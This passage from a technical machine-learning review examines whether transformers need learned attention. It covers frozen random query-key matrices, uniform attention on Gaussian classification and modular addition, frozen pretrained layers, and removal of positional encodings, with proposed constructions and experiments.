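An induction head can match tokens using frozen random matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ because its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, rather than from each token's own vector. Two unrelated random matrices don't by themselves give a higher score when two tokens are the same, but the matrices that control what the previous-token head writes are trainable, so training can adjust the keys to produce that match.

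The following argument, which is original here and ignores the rotary position encoding, shows how training could use this. Let $e_a$ be the vector of token $a$, and let $B = W_O W_V$ be the combined value and output matrix of the previous-token head. At the position after $a$, the second layer finds $B e_a$ in the stream and turns it into the key $W_K B e_a$. When $a$ appears again, its query is $W_Q e_a$. If training finds a $B$ for which $W_K B = W_Q$, the score for a match becomes

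$$(W_Q e_a)^{\top} (W_K B\, e_a) = \|W_Q e_a\|^2,$$

which is large and positive. For two different tokens it is $(W_Q e_a)^{\top}(W_Q e_b)$, which is close to zero when their vectors are roughly perpendicular. Each head in the retrieval model has 256 dimensions and the stream has 1,024, so a suitable $B$ exists for almost every random draw, and it has rank 256, exactly what a single head can provide. The value and output matrices of the first layer can thus make up for the random queries and keys of the second.

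The previous-token head also has its own frozen, random query and key matrices. Its rotary encoding makes scores depend on distance, and it needs a query and a key whose score peaks one token back. If every token vector contains the same component $c$, then $W_Q c$ and $W_K c$ together add to every score a term that depends only on distance. The query and key have 512 coordinates in total and $c$ has 1,024, so training can find a $c$ that produces any required pair. Nobody has checked whether Dong and colleagues' model works this way, but the construction shows how little the freeze limits the model when the embeddings and the value and output matrices remain trainable.

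### The Gaussian task needs only averages

The same reasoning suggests looking for a way around the frozen matrices in Chaudhry and Gadkari's task. A simple one is to use uniform attention, which is enough because the task doesn't require the network to compare the query with individual examples. This construction is original to this report, and nobody has tested it.

Write $s_i = +1$ for examples of class 1 and $s_i = -1$ for class 0. The average of all the examples, $\bar x$, estimates the shift $k$. Averaging the signed examples $s_i x_i$ gives an estimate of $\mu$, but a poor one, because the classes are rarely exactly balanced. Writing $\bar s$ for the average sign, the signed average is

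$$\frac1N \sum_i s_i x_i = \mu + \bar s\, k + \text{noise}.$$

With 32 examples $\bar s$ is typically about 0.18, and $k$ has a length of about 12. The unwanted term is therefore about twice as long as $\mu$ itself. Subtracting $\bar x$ from each example before applying the sign removes it:

$$\delta = \frac1N \sum_i s_i (x_i - \bar x) = (1-\bar s^2)\,\mu + \text{noise}.$$

The network can then answer according to the sign of $\delta^{\top}(x_q - \bar x)$, where $x_q$ is the query point. This rule also scores about 79%.

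Whether a transformer can compute this with two layers depends on how the input is encoded. Chaudhry and Gadkari add a linear projection of each point to a linear projection of its label, so each example is a single token containing both. Attention with fixed weights can average these tokens but can't multiply a point by its own label, so an MLP has to do the multiplication before the averaging. The steps fit into two layers as follows.

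1. Attention in the first layer averages all the tokens and delivers $\bar x$ to every position.
2. The first MLP computes $s_i(x_i - \bar x)$ at each example.
3. Attention in the second layer averages these and delivers $\delta$ to the query.
4. The second MLP computes $\delta^{\top}(x_q - \bar x)$.

An MLP can easily multiply a coordinate $a$ by a sign $s=\pm1$. Let $b$ be a constant larger than any value $a$ is likely to have, and let $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+bs) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+bs)$ equals $2a$ when $s=1$ and 0 when $s=-1$, so subtracting $a$ leaves $sa$. This takes two hidden units per coordinate, or 32 of the 512 available. (The network uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, which works closely enough.) The last step needs 16 products, and the MLP can build each from two squares, since $4uv = (u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2$. That leaves 16 hidden units for each square,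 which should be enough for a good approximation. The query also enters both averages with a weight of 1/33, a small effect that the last MLP can largely correct.

A network with frozen QK can produce exactly uniform attention. Each head's query matrix turns 128 numbers into 32, so it maps a 96-dimensional space of vectors to zero. If training puts all the information the task requires into that space, all of the head's scores are zero and it attends uniformly. The output matrices can zero out the contributions of the other three heads. The 96-dimensional spaces for one head in each layer share at least 64 dimensions, or 63 after normalisation, which is more than enough for 16 coordinates, a label and a constant. Making the constant large also limits how much normalisation distorts the other values.

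The previous section's result was only that a frozen network with enough heads could do the task. This construction works at the width Chaudhry and Gadkari used, and for practically any random draw of the frozen matrices. If their embeddings and MLPs were trainable, a good solution existed and training didn't reach it.

The appendix says that only the value and output matrices are trainable in the frozen-QK version. This probably refers only to the four attention matrices, because the appendix also says that the MLPs and embedding projections remain trainable even when all four are frozen. Read literally, though, it would mean that the MLPs and embeddings were frozen too, and the construction depends on both. The PyTorch encoder that Chaudhry and Gadkari used also normally stores the query, key and value matrices as one parameter, so freezing just two of them takes extra work. Their code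 is public, and listing the parameters that changed during training would show whether the MLPs and embeddings were trained and whether the query and key matrices stayed fixed.

The construction also complicates Dong and colleagues' proposal to use MixiT's score on a task to test whether the task requires reasoning from the context. The Gaussian task plainly requires such reasoning, yet an attention pattern that ignores the input is in principle enough to solve it.

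### Does the network need to learn a similarity metric?

Chaudhry and Gadkari's own results don't fit easily with the claim that the frozen network failed because it lacked a similarity metric. A metric would matter if the network labelled the query by finding examples close to it. They compared the trained network with a rule that averages the example labels, giving more weight to examples with a larger dot product with the query, and found a correlation of only about 0.33. They conclude that the network isn't smoothing labels by similarity. The first-layer heads instead seem to "vote", in the sense that their value and output matrices write in the direction of the final decision, although this evidence is correlational.

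The best support for their claim comes from a simpler model. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a single attention layer without a softmax or an MLP. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the model predicts class 1 with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x_q\right),$$

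where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_i$ is a label and $W$ is the part of the query-key product that training adjusts. They prove that gradient descent converges to the best $W$, which approaches $2\Lambda^{-1}$ for long prompts, where $\Lambda$ here stands for the covariance of the noise. In this model $W$ is the only trainable part and the only place where the examples meet the query. If someone froze it at random, the prediction would be close to useless. "Must learn a metric" would then be a fair description.

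Even there, little needs to be learned when the noise is the same in every direction, as in Chaudhry and Gadkari's task, because the best $W$ is then twice the identity matrix and the metric is an ordinary dot product. A full transformer can also form the product elsewhere, as the construction above does in its second MLP. Shen and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't carry over to this task, because it assumes that the two class centres are equally far from the origin (measured relative to the noise), which rules out a free shift.

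Some related tasks require selecting examples by similarity, such as when each class consists of many clusters and only the cluster near the query is informative. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that linear attention combines clusters in fixed proportions whatever the query is, while softmax attention can concentrate on the relevant one. With two clouds and a label on every example, the network has nothing to select.

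### Why training may have failed

Several fully trainable networks in Chaudhry and Gadkari's table also failed. When the points and labels were separate tokens, accuracy was 49.4% even with every attention matrix trainable. Two layers should be enough for that format, since one head can copy each label from the neighbouring position while another takes the average. With 20% of the example labels flipped, accuracy was 53.3%, although the class-average rule would reach about 74%. With 10% flipped, the interval is 23 points wide, which suggests that the network learned the task with some seeds and not with others. Giving the network more examples lowered accuracy slightly, when it should have raised it. This training recipe evidently fails easily on problems that a transformer can solve, and the failure with frozen QK may be another example.

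The difficulty may arise because the query's label depends on a three-way combination of example points, example labels and the query point, and a network that leaves out any of the three can only guess. Early in training, the useful signal is also small relative to the noise. The product $s_i x_i^{\top} x_q$ contains a term of size 1 that reveals the answer, but it also contains $s_i\|k\|^2$, which has a random sign and a typical size of around 144, or about 25 after averaging over 32 examples. Until the network learns to subtract the shift, it has little signal to learn from, and its loss may stay flat for a long time.

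Learned queries and keys could shorten that wait, because attention scores are products of a query and a key, and training can adjust those products directly. A frozen network has to form the product in an MLP or adapt its embeddings to a random matrix. Chaudhry and Gadkari's recipe succeeded on all three seeds with learned QK and failed on all three with random QK. If this account is right, their result shows that learned QK makes the task easier to learn, which is a weaker claim than that the task requires a learned metric.

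Dong and colleagues' retrieval experiment differed in several respects that might have spared them the problem.

| | Gaussian task | Retrieval task |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads per layer | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Width of the stream | 128 | 1,024 |
| Dimensions per head | 32 | 256 |
| Input | Linear projection of 16 numbers, plus a label | A trainable vector for each token |
| Learning rate | One for all versions | The best found for each model |

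The wider network gives each head eight times as many random directions, though that number is one quarter of the stream's width in both networks. The construction shows that 128 dimensions are enough to hold a solution, but extra width could still make one easier to find. With more random features, some are useful from the start, as MixiT's improvement on addition with more heads suggests. I expect width to help, but it can't be the whole explanation if the intact network learns the task reliably at width 128 and comes close to the ceiling.

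**Input embeddings.** In the retrieval task, every token has its own vector, so training can adjust each one to suit the frozen matrices. In the Gaussian task, all points share a single linear map. Training can change which directions the frozen heads receive, but it can't adjust points individually. This restriction matters much less for a solution based on averages than for matching tokens, because a linear map is enough to keep the input out of the directions that affect a head's attention scores.

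**Hyperparameter search.** Dong and colleagues fixed the size of their retrieval models and searched for the best learning rate for each one. Chaudhry and Gadkari list a single learning rate, 0.0003, and describe no separate tuning for the ablated versions. A rate that suits the intact network may not suit a frozen one. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves, under simplified assumptions about the architecture, that the query matrix can be replaced by the identity because other weights can absorb the change. In its experiments, such models match ordinary ones "when appropriately tuned". This change is milder than freezing QK because the key matrices stay trainable, so frozen QK should need at least as much tuning.

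Chaudhry and Gadkari trained for 20 epochs with 64 episodes per step. They generated new episodes throughout and don't give the number of steps per epoch, so the total amount of training is unclear. If the frozen network was on a plateau, more steps might have been enough for it to learn the task. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found something similar in networks without attention. On a classification task with two candidate labels in each context, MLPs given little compute appeared to level off at the loss of an even guess between the two labels, while those given more approached zero loss. Compute in that comparison covers both network size and training time, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

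Tong and Pehlevan also provide the closest experimental evidence that such tasks can be solved without learned queries and keys. They trained MLP-Mixers, which replace attention with an MLP that works across positions, to infer a linear relationship from examples in the context. The Mixers came close to the lowest possible error, even with long contexts. Plain MLPs matched them on short contexts but failed beyond 26 examples. So a network can learn from its context without attention, though how it mixes positions can determine whether training succeeds.

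Freezing QK doesn't have to make optimisation harder. In the one-layer model of *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, the output is linear in the trainable value vectors once the random query-key weights are fixed. Training with a convex loss is then a convex problem, with no poor local minima. This guarantee doesn't extend to Chaudhry and Gadkari's network, which, unlike the one-layer model, has a softmax, a trainable MLP and a second layer.

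Of the four differences, tuning and training length seem the most likely causes, because fully trainable networks also failed under the same recipe. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two, and greater width might have compensated for either.

### Runs that would decide

The most direct test would be to set the trainable weights according to the construction above, leave the query and key projections at their random values, and continue training. If accuracy stayed near 79%, training from a random start would be failing because it does not find a solution that the frozen network can represent. If accuracy were much lower before training continued, the cause would be one of the approximations in the construction, most likely the products in the last MLP.

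A longer run at the original width, with several learning rates and the loss recorded throughout, would test the plateau explanation. A sudden drop in loss after a long flat stretch would show that 20 epochs were too few. It would also be easy to remove the shift by setting $k=0$, which eliminates the misleading term. If a frozen network learned this easier version, that would show that random queries and keys aren't in themselves an obstacle to in-context classification.

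Swapping the two training recipes would test whether the disagreement comes from the task or the training. One run would train on the Gaussian task at width 1,024 and search for a learning rate. The other would train the retrieval model at width 128 with the single learning rate of 0.0003. If frozen QK succeeded in the first run and failed in the second, the recipe would explain the disagreement. If it still failed on the Gaussian task and succeeded on retrieval, the explanation would have to be something about the task, and the input embeddings would be the first thing to check.

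A fairer test of the similarity-metric claim would be to freeze the query and key matrices from a successfully trained network and train everything else from new random values. A comparison run would freeze the same matrices with their entries shuffled, which keeps the size of the weights but destroys what they had learned. If training succeeded only with the unshuffled matrices, even after tuning and longer training, the learned values would be doing something that the rest of the network couldn't easily replace.

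## Training with all attention frozen or made uniform

When only the query and key matrices are frozen, a network can still learn what information its attention heads move and where they write it. Other experiments restrict the network further by freezing all four attention matrices, imposing one attention pattern on every input, or freezing everything between the input and output layers.

### Fixed and random attention before 2026

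In 2020, Tay and colleagues built Synthesizer, a family of transformers that don't compute attention by comparing queries with keys. One version uses the same randomly initialized matrix as the attention pattern for every input. It translated almost as well as an ordinary transformer when they trained the matrix, but clearly worse when they froze it at its random values. In 2021, Lee-Thorp and colleagues published FNet, which has no attention weights and mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, a set of weighted sums whose weights never change. It kept 92 to 97% of BERT's accuracy on a collection of language-understanding tasks. The rest of the network was trained as usual in these models, as it was later in MixiT.

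Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding and output layers of their networks and left the layers between them random. These networks solved modular addition, decimal addition, bracket matching and looking up a value in the context. Training could change only how the tokens were presented to the random layers and how the result was read. Zhong and Andreas found that the successful networks worked in low-dimensional subspaces, so the embeddings seem to select directions in which the random layers already compute something useful.

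A later paper, *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), proves that a wide enough random transformer can, with probability one, reproduce any transformer with a given number of layers $L$ and heads per layer $H$. The embedding stores the target transformer's parameters. The proof needs a width that grows in proportion to $H^L$, which is 262,144 for six layers of eight heads, so the theorem does little to explain why small random networks succeed. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that, without any training, a suitable prompt can make a fully random one-layer transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples and giving more weight to those near the query.

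### When freezing attention changes nothing

Coser and colleagues froze all four attention matrices on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences. CIFAR10 and PathFinder use images flattened into sequences of 1,024 pixels. In PathFinder, the network must determine whether a path connects two points. In ListOps, it must compute the result of nested list operations. In Retrieval, it classifies whether two documents are related, and in Text, whether a film review is positive. It receives the documents and reviews one character at a time.

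They also tested self-pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of the task's own inputs and then trains on the labels with nothing frozen. The first stage lasted 200 epochs and the second lasted 100. The networks trained from scratch also trained on the labels for 100 epochs. The table gives each network's best percentage accuracy on held-out data.

| Task | From scratch | Attention frozen | Attention and MLPs frozen | Self-pretrained |
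|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 72.1 |
| PathFinder | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| ListOps | 40 | 40 | 30 | 56 |
| Retrieval | 78 | 78 | 67 | 88 |
| Text | 65 | 65 | 66 | 89 |

The CIFAR10 and PathFinder figures are averages over five seeds, and the others come from single runs.

The network trained from scratch was a poor baseline, because the last column shows that the same architecture can score 24 points higher on Text and 16 points higher on ListOps. The baseline could train its attention matrices but gained nothing from doing so, which is why freezing them didn't lower its scores. Freezing can have no effect because a baseline never learned to use attention, so the first two columns are not enough to conclude that four of the five tasks don't need learned attention.

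These results don't prove that the tasks need learned attention either, because no run froze attention at random values and then self-pretrained everything else. If such a network also reached 89% on Text, self-pretraining would be helping mainly through components other than attention.

A network with frozen attention can still learn simple features of an image, such as whether the top is bright or the centre dark. At a typical random initialization, the attention scores are small, so each position receives roughly the average of all positions. The MLPs can process each pixel together with its position before later layers average the results, which is enough to detect these features. They may help somewhat on CIFAR10 but are of little use for tracing a path. Averaging over many layers also makes the positions' vectors more alike, which is a separate confound.

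PathFinder is the only task on which the network trained from scratch depended on trained attention. Freezing attention reduced its accuracy to 50.0% on every seed. This is the best accuracy over all epochs, so varied guesses would probably have scored slightly above 50% in at least one epoch. The network may have given every image the same answer. Coser and colleagues also got exactly 50.0% on PathFinder with trainable attention, in single runs that replaced the additive positional encoding with ALiBi or with FIRE, which learns how the attention score should depend on distance. Self-pretraining didn't fix this. Training on PathFinder can evidently get stuck at 50% for more than one reason.

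### Fitting the data and generalising from it

Coser and colleagues attribute the difficulty to optimisation, because self-pretraining improves accuracy on the training data as well as on new data. Their CIFAR10 results only partly support this. The three-layer network trained from scratch reached 88% accuracy on the training images and 50% on the held-out ones, so it generalised poorly even though it fit most of the training data.

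A network pretrained on PathFinder images and then trained on CIFAR10 reached 97% on the CIFAR10 training images but only 57% on held-out images, compared with 96% and 72% for the self-pretrained network. Since the two networks fitted the training set about equally well, most of the benefit of self-pretraining on CIFAR10 seems to come from the kind of solution that training finds. Frozen attention may have helped slightly for a similar reason, since it leaves fewer trainable parameters with which to overfit.

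Extra training time can't explain the CIFAR10 gain, because ten epochs of self-pretraining already raised accuracy to 71%. Extra training time is harder to rule out on PathFinder, where accuracy rose from 73% after 100 epochs of self-pretraining to 77% after 150 and 85% after 200. A network trained on the labels alone for 300 epochs would be the natural comparison.

### Adding trained weights back

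The copying experiment by Coser and colleagues, described earlier, tests which weights are sufficient to carry this benefit. Its full results, including PathFinder, show that the parts interact strongly.

| Parts copied | CIFAR10 (%) | PathFinder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention, normalisation | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Attention, embedding | 57.8 | 70.9 |
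| Attention, normalisation, embedding | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| MLPs, normalisation, embedding | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

On CIFAR10, adding the normalisation parameters to the copied attention matrices lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, adding the embedding raised it by 4.6 points, and adding both raised it by 18.2 points. The embedding's contribution therefore depends on whether the normalisation parameters are also added.

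Taking the attention, normalisation and embedding weights from the self-pretrained network recovered 97% of the gain on CIFAR10 but only 61% on PathFinder. Recovering the rest on PathFinder also required the self-pretrained MLPs, which didn't help without the matching attention. Much of the gain therefore depends on the attention weights.

One-layer networks avoid part of this problem because no earlier layer can change the input to the copied attention. In these networks, Coser and colleagues copied only the query and key matrices.

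| Parts copied, one-layer network | CIFAR10 (%) | PathFinder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 67.2 |
| Query and key matrices only | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| Everything except query and key matrices | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| All | 60.3 | 70.5 |

Copying only the query and key (QK) matrices reproduced the whole gain, and copying the other parts without them gave little. This is the study's strongest evidence that learned QK matters. On PathFinder, however, it explains a three-point gain in a one-layer network, and nobody has shown that the 18-point gain in the four-layer network has the same source. The parts interact even with one layer, since copying the normalisation parameters along with QK gave only 52.1% on CIFAR10.

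The copied matrices also differ from random ones in size. In the deeper networks, self-pretraining made the first layer's query matrix about five times as large and its key matrix about six times as large on CIFAR10, and about 19 and 26 times as large on PathFinder. Attention scores scale with the product of the two matrices, so larger matrices can turn a nearly uniform pattern into a sharp one regardless of what else they have learned. Shuffling the entries of the copied matrices would control for this by keeping their size while destroying their structure, but Coser and colleagues report no such control.

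Training on labels from scratch moved the attention matrices, so the network can't have failed simply because its attention stayed where it started. The first layer's query matrix moved by 1.7 times its initial size on CIFAR10 and by 7.4 times on PathFinder. Self-pretraining moved the attention matrices further.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supplies the attention pattern by adding a bias to every head's scores in favour of the positions the task is known to require. On a task of learning a sparse linear map, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps converged in under 1,000 with the bias. The same happened with cellular automata, where each cell's next state depends on a few nearby cells. Learning which positions to attend to was the slow part of training on these tasks. The experiment requires knowing the right pattern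 beforehand, and nobody knows it for text such as a film review.

### What the labels fail to teach

The query and key matrices of the self-pretrained networks had learned to make each token attend mainly to its neighbours. In a small synthetic task, Coser and colleagues found that this pattern remained when they zeroed the input's content and left only the positional encodings. The matrices had turned absolute positions into a bias toward nearby tokens. Building such a bias into the attention scores also helped on CIFAR10 without pretraining, raising accuracy from 50.1% to 56.4% with ALiBi and 59.4% with FIRE.

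On the synthetic task, self-pretraining improved accuracy by about ten points. But it used 12,000 unlabelled sequences, while the labelled training set had 100, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

Their theoretical explanation starts from uniform attention over $L$ tokens. Let the scores be $\alpha\Delta_{ij}$, where $\Delta$ is a useful pattern and training controls only its strength $\alpha$. The classifier averages the attention outputs over all positions, so it receives

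$$\frac1L\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}X_j = \frac1L\sum_j\Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)X_j .$$

The inner sum is the total attention that token $j$ receives. Near $\alpha=0$, each weight changes at the rate $\frac1L(\Delta_{ij}-\bar\Delta_i)$, where $\bar\Delta_i$ is the average of row $i$. If every column of $\Delta$ sums to zero, these changes cancel in each token's total, so neither the average nor the loss changes, and the labels give no gradient towards the pattern.

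Attending to neighbours is nearly such a pattern. If the tokens form a ring, each has equally many neighbours, so every token receives a total attention of exactly one, however strong the preference for neighbours. The classifier then gets the plain average of the inputs. The loss is therefore the same for every value of $\alpha$, which is a stronger result than the zero gradient at the start. When the task is to fill in hidden inputs, the loss instead compares each position's output with that position's own content, so attending to neighbours reduces the error immediately if neighbouring inputs resemble each other.

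The networks in the benchmark also have an MLP between attention and the final average. The MLP can respond differently at each position, so changing where each position attends can still affect the average. Coser and colleagues therefore present the effect identified in the proof as one thing that could slow learning from labels.

### Uniform attention on modular addition

In the long-sequence tasks, attention was useful but hard to learn. For some arithmetic tasks, learned attention may be unnecessary and even slow training down. Yildirim tested this on addition modulo 113. The network reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and must give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Small transformers often "grok" this task, meaning that they fit the training pairs early, stay near chance on the others for a long time, and then generalise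 quite suddenly.

Yildirim set all attention scores to zero, so each of the three tokens received a weight of one third. A network with ordinary layer normalisation then reached 100% test accuracy on all ten seeds.

Addition permits this because $a+b=b+a$, so a sum that forgets the order loses nothing the answer needs. The calculation can be quite simple. Choose a whole number $k$ between 1 and 112, let $\theta_a = 2\pi ka/113$, and represent $a$ by the point $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a)$ on a circle. Uniform attention adds the points for $a$ and $b$, up to a constant factor, giving coordinates

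$$u=\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\qquad v=\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b.$$

An MLP can approximate the products $u^2-v^2$ and $2uv$. The output layer then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$(u^2-v^2)\cos\theta_c+2uv\sin\theta_c = 4\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

The last factor is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The squared factor is never zero, because 113 is odd, but it can be very small, so a network does better with several values of $k$. Yildirim found that keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of test accuracy in the successful networks he analysed.

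He also reports that uniform attention removed the delay before generalisation, and suggests that learned attention slows training by letting the network memorise particular pairs. This claim has weaker support than the accuracy result. The training curves show one seed, and the table for uniform attention gives peak accuracies but not the epoch at which each run generalised. The uniform runs lasted 20,000 epochs. With learned attention, the same kind of network took 54,160 epochs on average at the lower of his two learning rates and 7,800 at the higher one, so reaching 100% within 20,000 epochs doesn't necessarily mean that training was faster. He also changed AdamW's second decay rate from 0.999 to 0.98 for the uniform runs.

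Uniform attention gave no such speedup when the task was composing permutations, where order matters. This fits the idea that the restriction helps when it matches a symmetry of the task.

### Separating the factors

Yildirim's second way to speed up training was to force every vector in the residual stream to unit length. That design also changed the output layer, and some versions changed the weight decay (the steady pull of weights towards zero) or the initial embeddings. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) separated the effects of these changes with 960 training runs. In their main experiment, they tried all 16 combinations of four choices: unit-length vectors in the stream, output weights normalised to unit length, output scores multiplied by 10, and weight decay.

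Each cell below shows how many of ten runs exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and the average epoch at which those runs first did so.

| Output weights normalised | Scores multiplied by | Weight decay | Ordinary stream | Unit-length stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | 10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | No | 0 | 9 (911) |
| Yes | 10 | No | 0 | 10 (1,240) |
| No | 1 | Yes | 2 (44,100) | 10 (4,500) |
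| No | 10 | Yes | 10 (21,900) | 10 (2,760) |
| Yes | 1 | Yes | 10 (24,680) | 10 (660) |
| Yes | 10 | Yes | 10 (9,420) | 10 (820) |

Networks without unit-length vectors generalised if they had weight decay, while networks with them failed to generalise if they had neither weight decay nor normalised output weights. Where both designs succeeded, unit length made generalisation 8 to 37 times faster. Unit length also changes the size of the vector that enters the output layer, so Hampton and colleagues could not separate the effect of the geometry on speed from that of the output scale.

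All 16 combinations used learned attention. A separate control with uniform attention confirmed that addition doesn't need learned attention. The benefit of uniform attention depended on how slow the network was to begin with. The plain network with weight decay generalised in two of ten runs with learned attention, at about 44,100 epochs, and in all ten with uniform attention, at about 4,880. A design that was already fast, combining the unit-length stream with specially chosen embeddings, took 720 epochs on average with learned attention and 680 with uniform attention. That difference is too small to mean anything, because accuracy was measured every 200 epochs.

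The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The plain network of Hampton and colleagues has no layer normalisation, whereas Yildirim's baseline does. With the same learning rate and learned attention, Yildirim's baseline generalised on every seed, at 7,800 epochs on average, so 4,880 epochs would be a modest improvement over it.

Symmetry may also explain the speed-up, though neither study tests this. As shown earlier, a network with one layer, uniform attention and no normalisation gives the same answer to $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$, so training on one order also trains the network on the other. The training set has 30% of the ordered pairs, but it includes about 51% of the unordered pairs in at least one order, since $1-0.7^2=0.51$. Such a network would get about 30% of the test pairs right just by memorising the training set, which contains their mirror images, so some early rise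 in test accuracy is automatic. To check whether this accounts for the speed-up, one could add the mirror image of every training pair, test only on pairs absent in both orders, and compare learned with uniform attention.

Subtraction would be another useful control. A network that can't detect the order of its inputs must give the same answer for $a-b$ and $b-a$, so it can't get both right unless $a=b$. Neither study reports results for subtraction with uniform attention.

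Hampton and colleagues also found that peak accuracy can be misleading. In a separate set of two-layer runs, all 25 plain networks exceeded 95%, but 22 later dropped below it at least once. The design with the unit-length stream and specially chosen embeddings had such drops in seven of 25 runs, but five of its networks ended training below 95%, compared with two of the plain ones.

### Frozen random and frozen pretrained networks

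A random frozen network and a pretrained frozen network have the same architecture, so any difference between them should come from the values of their weights. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) made this comparison using Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight language model, freezing between one and six of its 60 layers and training small input and output parts around them for tasks without text. Each layer has about 488 million parameters, so the frozen part was much larger than the networks discussed so far.

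The widest gap came from a simulated robot-arm task with two cubes. With one pretrained layer, the average success rate was 60.2%, compared with 0.9% for the same layer set to random values. Of the three pretrained runs, two peaked at 96% and 88%, and the other collapsed to 0%. A conventional 95% interval for the pretrained average would extend below 0% and above 100%. The runs still show that training can succeed with the pretrained layer, while all three runs with the random layer failed.

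Bektursun considers the random Gemma layer a flawed control. Gemma doesn't divide attention scores by the square root of the head dimension, as most transformers do. With 168 dimensions per head, this makes the scores about 13 times as large, and with random weights, nearly all of a token's attention goes to a single arbitrary token. So he built another random network of the same width, in the style of GPT-2, with the usual scaling. It also failed on the robot task, but he ran that test with only one seed.

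He measured the percentage of wrong bits at length 30 on four simpler tasks. Guessing gets 50% of bits wrong. Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, and associative recall means looking up the item paired with a given one. The last column shows results for a small transformer trained from scratch, with about as many trainable parameters as his larger Gemma set-ups.

| Task | Frozen random, usual scaling (%) | Frozen pretrained (%) | Small, fully trained (%) |
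|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 28–31 | 18 | 7 |
| Binary addition | 38 | 21 | – |
| Rule 90 | 47–49 | 25 | 16 |
| Associative recall | – | 5 | 43 |

The pretrained layers beat the random ones on all three tasks where both were tested, although the random network was run with only two seeds. The small trained transformer did even better on copying and Rule 90, so frozen pretrained weights gave a large advantage only on associative recall.

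The choice of task also affects how important pretraining looks. On a different robot task, the random Gemma layer succeeded 86.9% of the time despite its badly scaled attention, while the pretrained layer reached 97.3%. That gap is about 10 points, compared with 59 on the cube task.

These comparisons freeze whole layers, including their MLPs, so they can't show that pretrained attention in particular is responsible. Bektursun also adjusted the inputs to match the statistics of Gemma's activations on English prose. The adjustment may matter a good deal, because Coser and colleagues' self-pretrained attention matrices helped little when their inputs came from a fresh embedding. Running the pretrained layers without the adjustment would test this. Replacing only the layers' attention matrices with shuffled copies would show how much of the advantage depends on attention.

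## Removing positional encodings

The experiments so far restricted how a network moves information between tokens. Removing the positional encoding instead takes away the explicit signal of each token's position. Performance may stay the same, drop slightly or collapse, depending on whether the task needs token order and whether the network can recover that order another way.

### With and without a causal mask

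In 2022, Haviv and colleagues trained language models without any positional encoding. Models that read from left to right through a causal mask kept most of their performance, but models trained like BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, did not. The symmetry argument given earlier explains the BERT-style result, since a model with no causal mask and no positional encoding receives its text as an unordered collection of words. Haviv and colleagues suggested that the causal mask helps because it lets the model infer how many tokens come before each one.

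Removing positional encodings can hurt performance even when a model has a causal mask. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained causal language models with and without rotary encodings on 16 billion tokens of web text. The model without encodings predicted text worse throughout training. When the task doesn't depend on order, removing the encodings can do no harm even in a network without a mask, as on Chaudhry and Gadkari's Gaussian task.

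Removing positional encodings can also improve length generalisation, the ability to solve problems longer than those seen in training. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared causal transformers with several common encodings and with none on reasoning and arithmetic tasks, and the models without an encoding did best overall. One likely reason is that, on longer inputs, encodings produce position signals that were absent from training, such as larger rotation angles, and models without an encoding don't receive these signals.

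Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so removing their positional encodings can remove all information about position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied trained networks that divide an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. Four of the networks used rotary encodings, with separate rotations for rows and columns. When the researchers switched off every rotation, simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal vectors identified a patch's row or column no better than chance. When they switched off the rotations in only the first six of 12 blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50–71% of the lost spatial structure, because every block applies the rotations afresh. In networks with an additive encoding, by contrast, no later block restored position after they deleted the features that carried it near the start.

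They also tested a network trained with both rotary and additive encodings. Switching off its rotations cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 80.5% to 37.4%. Yet its internal vectors still contained position, and the classifiers identified a patch's exact location slightly more often than before (88.6% against 85.1%). The network had learned to get position through the rotations and couldn't use the position information in its vectors instead. The task itself doesn't require rotations, because two other networks in the study, one rotary and one additive, matched each other's accuracy with the same training recipe.

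### One causal block

Depth matters as well as the mask. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) trained a small causal transformer to plan experiments. In one example, the transformer uses earlier infusion rates and measured drug concentrations to choose the infusion rate for each of 24 hours. Its score is a lower bound on how much the experiment reveals about the way the body absorbs the drug.

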